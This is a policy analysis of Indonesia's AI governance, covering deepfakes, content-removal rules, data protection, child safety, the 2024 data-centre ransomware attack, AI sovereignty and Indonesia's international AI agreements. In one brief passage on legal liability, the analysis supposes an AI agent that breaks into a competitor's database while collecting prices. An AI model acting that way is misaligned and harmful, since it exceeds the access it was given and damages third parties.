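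In January 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that candidates may not use pictures of themselves that they have manipulated excessively with AI. The ruling would apply more easily to a flattering AI-edited portrait on a campaign poster than to an AI-generated speech by a dead president.

Authorities can act more easily against fakes of politicians when someone uses them for fraud, which is a crime whatever the tool. In early 2025, police arrested men who had used deepfakes of Prabowo to collect fees for government aid that did not exist. The authorities had no equally simple basis for acting against a video from the same year in which the finance minister, Sri Mulyani, appeared to call teachers a burden on the state.

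### Who decides what is prohibited

Ministerial Regulation 5 defines prohibited content as anything that breaks the law, anything that causes public anxiety and disturbs public order, and anything that gives access to prohibited material. Human Rights Watch (2021), which joined a coalition calling for the regulation's repeal, pointed out that the last category includes VPNs. Content that causes public anxiety also counts as urgent, so the four-hour deadline applies to one of the vaguest categories.

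Nenden Sekar Arum, director of the digital rights group SAFEnet, argues that such wording gives officials too much discretion and leads platforms to delete legitimate posts for fear of fines, which can reach Rp500 million (about $30,000) per item (Shabrina (2025), in *Komdigi's SAMAN system raises concerns over freedom of expression*). ELSAM, a human rights research institute in Jakarta, raised similar objections in 2022. Its director at the time, Wahyudi Djafar, later joined the AI roadmap task force.

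According to Malichatoen's paper, X told two accounts in June 2025 that the ministry had reported their posts about the mass rapes during the May 1998 riots. One post gave the number of victims and criticised the culture minister for leaving them out of a new official history. The posts posed no obvious public danger.

Malichatoen also objects that the ministry verifies complaints, orders removals and hears objections with no independent body involved. AJI wants the Press Council to review cases that involve journalism. Courts can intervene later. In 2020 an administrative court found the government's internet shutdown in Papua unlawful, but the ruling came months after the shutdown, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court upheld the ministry's power to cut access without a court order.

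The ministry says it enforces the law proportionately and prefers persuasion. When Sabar wrote to OpenAI and the others, he said, "We are always open to dialogue". Hafid argues that platforms that profit from Indonesian users must obey Indonesian law. Hafid's argument explains why the rules should apply to foreign companies, but it does not address the complaints that the rules are vague or that nobody outside the ministry checks its decisions.

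Komdigi's internal review, *Laporan Hasil Evaluasi Peraturan Perundang-undangan Bidang Komunikasi dan Informasi* (2025), concludes that both Government Regulation 71 and Ministerial Regulation 5 must change to fit the 2024 amendments to the ITE Law. Many of its proposals are technical, such as updating references to the business licensing system, but it also recommends repealing a muddled article on giving law enforcement access to users' data. SAFEnet's *Analysis of Indonesia MR5/2020 concerning Private Electronic System Operators* had criticised the lack of independent supervision of such access.

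### Personal data and automated decisions

The PDP Law covers some AI harms that do not involve prohibited content. Article 10 lets people object to a decision based only on automated processing if it has legal consequences or affects them significantly. For example, a job applicant could object if a recruitment site's software rejected her before anyone read her application. The article probably does not apply if a manager makes the final choice after seeing the software's score, even if the manager always follows the score.

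Article 34 requires a risk assessment before high-risk processing starts. High-risk processing includes much of what AI companies do: automated decisions with significant effects, large-scale processing, systematic scoring or monitoring of people, and the use of sensitive data such as biometrics or of new technology. A company that skips the assessment can face a warning, a suspension of its processing, an order to delete data, or a fine of up to 2 percent of annual revenue. For a large company, the maximum fine would be far larger than any penalty under SAMAN. The law also makes it a crime to falsify personal data for gain in a way that harms others, which might cover some deepfakes.

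Enforcement is the weak point of the data protection law. Companies had to comply fully from October 2024, but in July 2026 the government was still setting up the authority meant to supervise them. Nezar Patria then expected the presidential regulation for the authority within two months, according to RRI's *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation* (2026).

He described the authority as independent, with its own structure, but said it would report to the president through Komdigi. This is awkward because the law also covers government bodies, so the authority may have to investigate the ministry itself. It would have had to do so after the 2024 attack on a national data centre under Kominfo's responsibility.

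### Children, chatbots and recommendations

PP Tunas, the 2025 government regulation on protecting children online, covers services designed for children and those that children are likely to use, which can include a general chatbot. Operators assess their own services against seven risks: contact with strangers, harmful content, exploitation of children as consumers, threats to children's data, addiction, harm to mental health, and harm to physical health. The ministry then classifies each service as low-risk or high-risk, and a high score on any one risk is enough to make it high-risk.

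| Age | Accounts a child may have, with a parent's consent |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | Low-risk services designed for children |
| 13 to 15 | Low-risk services |
| 16 and 17 | Low-risk and high-risk services |

Prabowo announced the regulation in March 2025 and gave operators up to two years to adapt. The ministry started enforcing the age limits sooner, on 28 March 2026, with eight services it considered high-risk: YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, X, Bigo Live and Roblox. YouTube moved to comply after a warning in April, and by May the government was also considering restrictions on online shops, Marketech APAC reported.

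That first list contained no stand-alone chatbot. A companion app that encourages a 14-year-old to keep talking all night could easily score high for addiction or mental health risks, and the child would then have to wait until 16 for an account. But the age limits apply to accounts, and some chatbots don't require one. For those chatbots, the operator's duties to filter content and design the service safely matter more.

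The regulation covers recommendation systems in two ways. A feed that keeps children watching for hours adds to the addiction score, and operators are generally banned from profiling children, a method many feeds use to choose what to show next. Both protections depend on the operator knowing that the user is a child. A child who enters a false birth date will get the adult feed unless the operator has a better way to check age.

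Hafid stressed again in October 2026 that children need protection as AI develops, and Indonesia joined an international coalition on child safety (CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bicara Perlindungan Anak di Tengah Laju Perkembangan AI* (2026)).

### Attacks by AI agents

In November 2026, CNN Indonesia reported planned rules on attacks by AI agents, which would add to existing law. The ITE Law already makes it a crime to break into or disrupt a computer system, whether a person does so directly or tells an AI agent to do it.

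The law is less clear when nobody gave that order. Since 2008 it has recognised "electronic agents", programs that act automatically on someone's behalf, and it generally holds their operator responsible for the transactions they carry out. Its drafters were thinking of automated sales. If a company asks an agent to collect prices from a competitor's website and the agent breaks into the site's database to get them, prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone intended the crime. New rules could require operators to limit what agents may access, keep records of their actions and report attacks, but a new criminal offence would need a statute.

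## AI sovereignty and Indonesia's positions abroad

Indonesian officials use "AI sovereignty" to describe Indonesia's goal of controlling the data, computing, models and rules that its use of AI depends on. A country can control some of these without controlling the others. For example, it can keep data at home but rent the software that processes it, or write strict rules for AI models that it could not build.

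Komdigi's statements on sovereignty use more than one of these meanings. In July 2026, Nezar Patria spoke of AI independence through local models, computing infrastructure and digital talent, according to Republika's *Wamenkomdigi* (2026). BeritaSatu's *4 Agenda Kemenkomdigi Perkuat Kedaulatan Digital Indonesia* (2026) describes the ministry's four-point agenda for digital sovereignty, which adds mapping infrastructure and aligning regulations. Meutya Hafid has used "sovereign" in another sense, to mean the freedom to decide how fast Indonesia develops AI.

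### Data at home: the 2024 attack

Government Regulation 71 of 2019 generally requires public bodies to keep their systems and data in Indonesia, where Indonesian courts and officials can reach them. Private operators may store data abroad if the authorities can still supervise them.

In June 2024 the government lost access to much of the data it had stored in Indonesia. Ransomware, software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them, struck the temporary National Data Centre, which Kominfo was using while the government built a permanent one in Bekasi, near Jakarta. The government refused to pay the $8 million ransom. The attack hit more than 280 agencies, according to Bloomberg's *Indonesia’s Biggest Cyber-Attack Prompts Data Center Audit* (2024). Immigration officers had to write down passport and flight details by hand, and thousands of scholarship holders'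 records disappeared.

The head of BSSN, the cybersecurity agency, told parliament that 98 percent of the government data in one of the two compromised centres had no backup. Reuters' *Bulk of Indonesia data hit by cyber attack not backed up* (2024) reports that Budi Arie Setiadi, then the minister, said backup capacity was available but optional, and that agencies had not used it because of tight budgets. Meutya Hafid, who chaired the parliamentary commission and became minister four months later, rejected the agency's description of this as a governance problem and called it "stupidity".

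The government had salvaged only 2 percent of the data when the hackers apologised and released a working decryption key. President Joko Widodo ordered an audit and immediate backups. Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, the director general of informatics applications, resigned on 4 July, saying he was "morally responsible". More than 23,000 people signed a petition calling for Budi Arie to resign too, but he stayed until the change of government in October.

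The investigation that followed further damaged the ministry. In March 2026 the Jakarta Corruption Court sentenced Semuel to six years in prison and Bambang Dwi Anggono, another former official, to nine. According to The Star's *Former Indonesian communications ministry officials jailed in data centre graft case* (2026), the judges found that officials had dropped requirements from the tender for the temporary centres so that Lintasarta, a subsidiary of the telecommunications group Indosat, could win. The judges put the state's loss at Rp140.8 billion (more than $8 million), about as much as the ransom.

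Bloomberg reports that a subsidiary of state-owned Telkom, not Lintasarta, managed the centre that the hackers attacked, so the rigged tender does not by itself explain the missing backups. But Semuel's directorate general had also supervised private online services, and companies that Komdigi now tells to run secure AI systems can point to how the ministry ran its own systems.

Storing data in Indonesia does not always prevent foreign governments from obtaining it. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American providers wherever they store it. An American company that holds an Indonesian agency's data in Jakarta must therefore obey US law as well as Indonesian law.

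### Foreign chips and local models

Microsoft opened a group of data centres in Indonesia in 2025 as part of a $1.7 billion investment. A bank in Jakarta can now use Microsoft's cloud without sending its customers' data overseas, but Microsoft still owns the machines, sets the prices and decides which AI models to offer.

Indosat's work with NVIDIA, the American company whose chips run much of the world's AI, gives an Indonesian firm more of a role. In April 2024 the two companies planned a $200 million AI centre in Surakarta. Lintasarta, the company at the centre of the corruption case, rents out NVIDIA chips through a cloud service called GPU Merdeka ("merdeka" means "independent" in Indonesian). The independence is limited, because the US government decides who may buy NVIDIA's best chips, and groups from Qatar and Hong Kong together hold most of Indosat's shares.

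Computing capacity in Indonesia may not go to local customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 advanced NVIDIA chips in Indonesia through Indosat. The deal is good business for Indosat, but Indonesian researchers don't benefit from chips reserved for another customer.

Sahabat-AI is Indonesia's best-known attempt to build its own AI model. Indosat and GoTo, the group behind the ride-hailing app Gojek, launched it in November 2024 as a family of open language models for Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. The developers took models released by Meta and Google, including versions that the research programme AI Singapore had adapted for Southeast Asia, and trained them further on local text.

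This is still a useful form of control. Anyone can download Sahabat-AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a hospital in Surabaya could run the model on its own computers and keep using it even if every foreign supplier left. But the hospital's model would still reflect whatever Meta or Google did in the original training, and developers who want a much stronger base model would have to wait for another company to release one.

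The government mainly proposes to fund more domestic AI work through a "sovereign AI fund". Under the draft roadmap, Danantara, the wealth fund that Prabowo launched in 2025, would handle most of it. The draft also suggests tax and other fiscal incentives for AI researchers, according to Reuters, whose report does not give the fund's size. A modest fund could pay for researchers and for collections of text and speech in regional languages, which foreign companies have little commercial reason to produce, but not for a serious attempt to compete with the largest American or Chinese models.

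Derwin Suhartono, the AI professor, told Reuters that Indonesia was not yet competitive and might remain a customer of foreign companies. Other analysts pointed to the shortage of chips and skilled workers. Nezar Patria replies that local models, computing and talent will together strengthen Indonesia's position in the global supply chain. The evidence so far supports Suhartono's view. The investments bring computing to Indonesia, and Sahabat-AI adds local languages to existing models, but the most expensive parts of both still come from abroad.

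### Training targets

Indonesia needs 9 million additional technology workers by 2030, according to Irakli Khodeli, head of UNESCO's AI ethics unit (Tasyarani (2025), in *RI on course for ethical AI despite capacity gaps, UNESCO says*). The ministry has two large training schemes that could help. elevAIte Indonesia, which it launched with Microsoft in December 2024, aimed to teach AI skills to one million people. The Digital Talent Scholarship, through which the ministry has offered free courses since 2018, aimed to enrol 100,000 people in 2024.

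Even if elevAIte met its target and every participant became a technology worker, it would cover only a ninth of the shortage. The scholarship would need 90 years at its 2024 rate to fill it. Many participants want to use AI in their current jobs, which is worthwhile but does not produce people who can train or audit a model. Enrolment is therefore a poor measure of results. The ministry would learn more by checking a year later how many participants had found technical work or were using what they learned.

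### UNESCO's readiness assessment

Between May and October 2024, Kominfo and UNESCO assessed how ready Indonesia was for AI. They used a standard set of quantitative and qualitative questions on law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. More than 500 people took part in consultations in five regions, from Aceh to Bali, and Indonesia became the first country in Southeast Asia to complete the assessment, according to UNESCO (2024).

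In the consultations, people in rural areas worried mainly about jobs, while those in cities put more emphasis on responsible use. The consultations were not an opinion poll, so this difference is only suggestive. The assessment also found that few people knew AI could reinforce discrimination, despite the country's many ethnic groups, and that AI research received less money than in neighbouring countries. Khodeli later pointed out that about 12 percent of women graduates had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 27 percent of men.

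UNESCO recommended building on the 2023 circular with regulations, improving access to AI education and computing outside the capital, and creating a national AI agency to coordinate policy and set standards. The agency proposal was awkward for Kominfo, UNESCO's partner in the assessment, because the agency could take over much of the ministry's role. The draft roadmap instead gives the coordination to a task force under the minister.

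Indonesia has since used the assessment as a credential. Meutya Hafid represented Prabowo at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and Nezar Patria said afterwards that Indonesia's participation in the assessment had won "remarkable appreciation" there (Antara's *Indonesia showcases readiness for AI at global summit in Paris*). But completing the assessment shows only that a government examined itself, not that it was ready.

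### What Indonesia has signed

Indonesia has joined almost every large international discussion of AI rules, including rival ones. Very little of what it has endorsed is binding.

| Text or forum | Indonesia's part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Endorsed them as a member | Political commitment |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | Adopted it with the other member states | Not binding, though members report on their progress |
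| Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summit statements, 2023–2025 | Signed all three | Political commitments |
| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, 2024 | Endorsed it with the region's other digital ministers | Voluntary |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, from 2024 | Joined the consensus | Recommendations |
| OECD AI Principles | Must take a position on them to join the OECD | Not binding, but part of the entry review |
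| Hiroshima AI Process | Takes part in its Friends Group | Voluntary code for AI developers |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Signed the founding agreement | A treaty, binding once it is in force for Indonesia |

When Indonesia led the G20 in 2022, Kominfo chaired the group's work on the digital economy and chose connectivity, digital skills and cross-border data flows as its themes. AI was not yet a priority, and ChatGPT appeared two weeks after the leaders' summit in Bali. The next year Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. It also signed the Paris statement of 2025, which put more weight on access and inclusion, although the United States and Britain did not sign.

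The ASEAN guide is closest to the ministry's approach. It gives companies seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centred design. It also suggests how to apply them, for instance by matching the level of human involvement in a system to its risk. It leaves each government free to decide whether to legislate. The 2023 circular adds little for companies that follow the guide.

The OECD's principles may have more effect, even though they are not binding. In 2024 Indonesia began talks on joining the organisation, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Members review a candidate's laws and practices and decide by consensus whether to admit it. They could therefore ask how Indonesia holds AI developers accountable, and a voluntary circular would be weak evidence that it does.

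In March 2026, the ministry's secretary general, Ismail, spoke in Tokyo at a meeting of the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries started in 2023. He called for common standards for trustworthy AI and for help to developing countries (Batam News Asia's *Indonesia Prepares AI Presidential Regulation to Balance Innovation and Accountability* (2026)). Four months later, Indonesia joined an organisation that China had initiated.

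### China's organisation and the United States

On 16 July 2026 Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). President Prabowo had given the instruction at a cabinet meeting three days earlier, according to Antara's *Indonesia joins China-initiated global AI cooperation body* (2026). Airlangga led a delegation that included Komdigi's deputy minister, Angga Raka Prabowo. Although Komdigi may lead on AI at home, the president had the economic minister sign Indonesia's most important international agreement on AI so far.

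The 29 original signatories include Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia, but not the United States, Japan or any member of the European Union. Vietnam and Brunei were among those that signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). The agreement gives WAICO legal personality and commits it to the UN Charter, a "human-centric" approach and wide consultation. Angga said membership would help align Indonesia's AI governance with international best practice (Antara, *Indonesia strengthens AI governance through WAICO membership*, 2026).

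That article describes WAICO as established under the UN framework, which could mislead because WAICO is not a UN agency. The UN secretary-general attended the signing, but *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation.

WAICO's stated aims do not amount to rules for AI companies either. Under Indonesian law, the government must ratify such a treaty by statute or presidential regulation, after which Indonesia would have obligations as a member of the organisation. Membership would probably not affect a chatbot company in Jakarta unless Indonesia later turned WAICO standards into domestic rules. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Indonesia Joins China-Initiated AI Body as Its Own Rulebook Takes Shape* points out that Indonesia signed before its own AI regulations had taken effect. Indonesian officials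 may therefore be negotiating international standards before they have decided what rules they want at home.

The more immediate risk concerns the United States. *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) reports that a recent trade agreement requires Indonesia to consult Washington before entering digital trade pacts that could jeopardise American interests. WAICO's founding agreement is hard to classify as a trade pact because it deals with cooperation and governance. But analysts warned that membership could limit Indonesia's access to American models and proprietary technology. American officials could also become more cautious about export licences for chips without proving a breach of the trade agreement.

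Indonesia takes this risk because of its traditional "free and active" foreign policy, under which it avoids formal alliances and tries to work with every major power. It joined BRICS, the group that includes China and Russia, in January 2025 while continuing its application to the OECD. Indonesia buys chips from one side and may want training and infrastructure from the other, so joining both camps' forums makes sense as long as neither demands exclusivity.

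### Pace, access and human control

Meutya Hafid gave the broadest account of sovereignty at Bali Tech Week on 19 October 2026. She said President Trump was urging technology companies to move faster, while some AI companies felt the current speed was too high. She argued that neither other countries nor technology companies should decide Indonesia's pace: "we determine it ourselves, as a sovereign nation" (Sudrajat (2026), in *Menkomdigi Ungkap Indonesia Harus Tentukan Kecepatan Pengembangan “AI” Secara Berdaulat*). She also promised "predictable regulations" and said the ministry had consulted technology companies extensively on many of its rules.

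Indonesia can decide how quickly its schools, hospitals and ministries adopt AI, but it has much less influence over how quickly the technology advances. If an American company releases a model that can run cyberattacks, Indonesian networks face the danger whether or not any Indonesian agency uses it. Hafid seems aware of such risks. In June she met Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI and one of the best-known voices on its dangers, and stressed the need for regulation to reduce them (CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi bertemu 'Bapak AI' dunia, ini yang dibahas* (2026)).

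Poor internet connections also slow AI adoption. Sudrajat reports that about 82 percent of Indonesians are online, but only about 21 percent of households have fixed broadband, and some 2,000 villages and settlements still lack 4G.

On 17 November, Prabowo told the leaders of Japan and Southeast Asia in Manila that safe use of AI required "real and effective human control" (Putra (2026), in *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia*). Two days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, he argued that developing countries must not be only consumers of technology, and that they needed access to AI, skills and research, and a say in the technology's direction (Prayoga (2026), in *Prabowo Minta Negara Berkembang Tak Cuma jadi Konsumen AI, Dorong Akses Ristek*).

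In principle, Indonesia can want more access to AI, insist that people stay in charge of it and reserve the right to go slowly where the risks are high, but these positions are harder to reconcile in practice. The quickest way to get access is to buy more from foreign companies, which deepens the dependence that Prabowo complains about. And if Indonesia wants a say in how others develop AI, it has to accept that they may want a say in its policy, as the consultation clause in the US trade agreement shows.

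Human control is the theme on which Indonesia could do the most alone. For example, the government could require that any AI decision to cut off a family's social assistance be reviewed by an official with the time and authority to overturn it. The PDP Law's right to object to automated decisions does not guarantee such a review. Prabowo could ask for that guarantee in the ethics regulation before he signs it.
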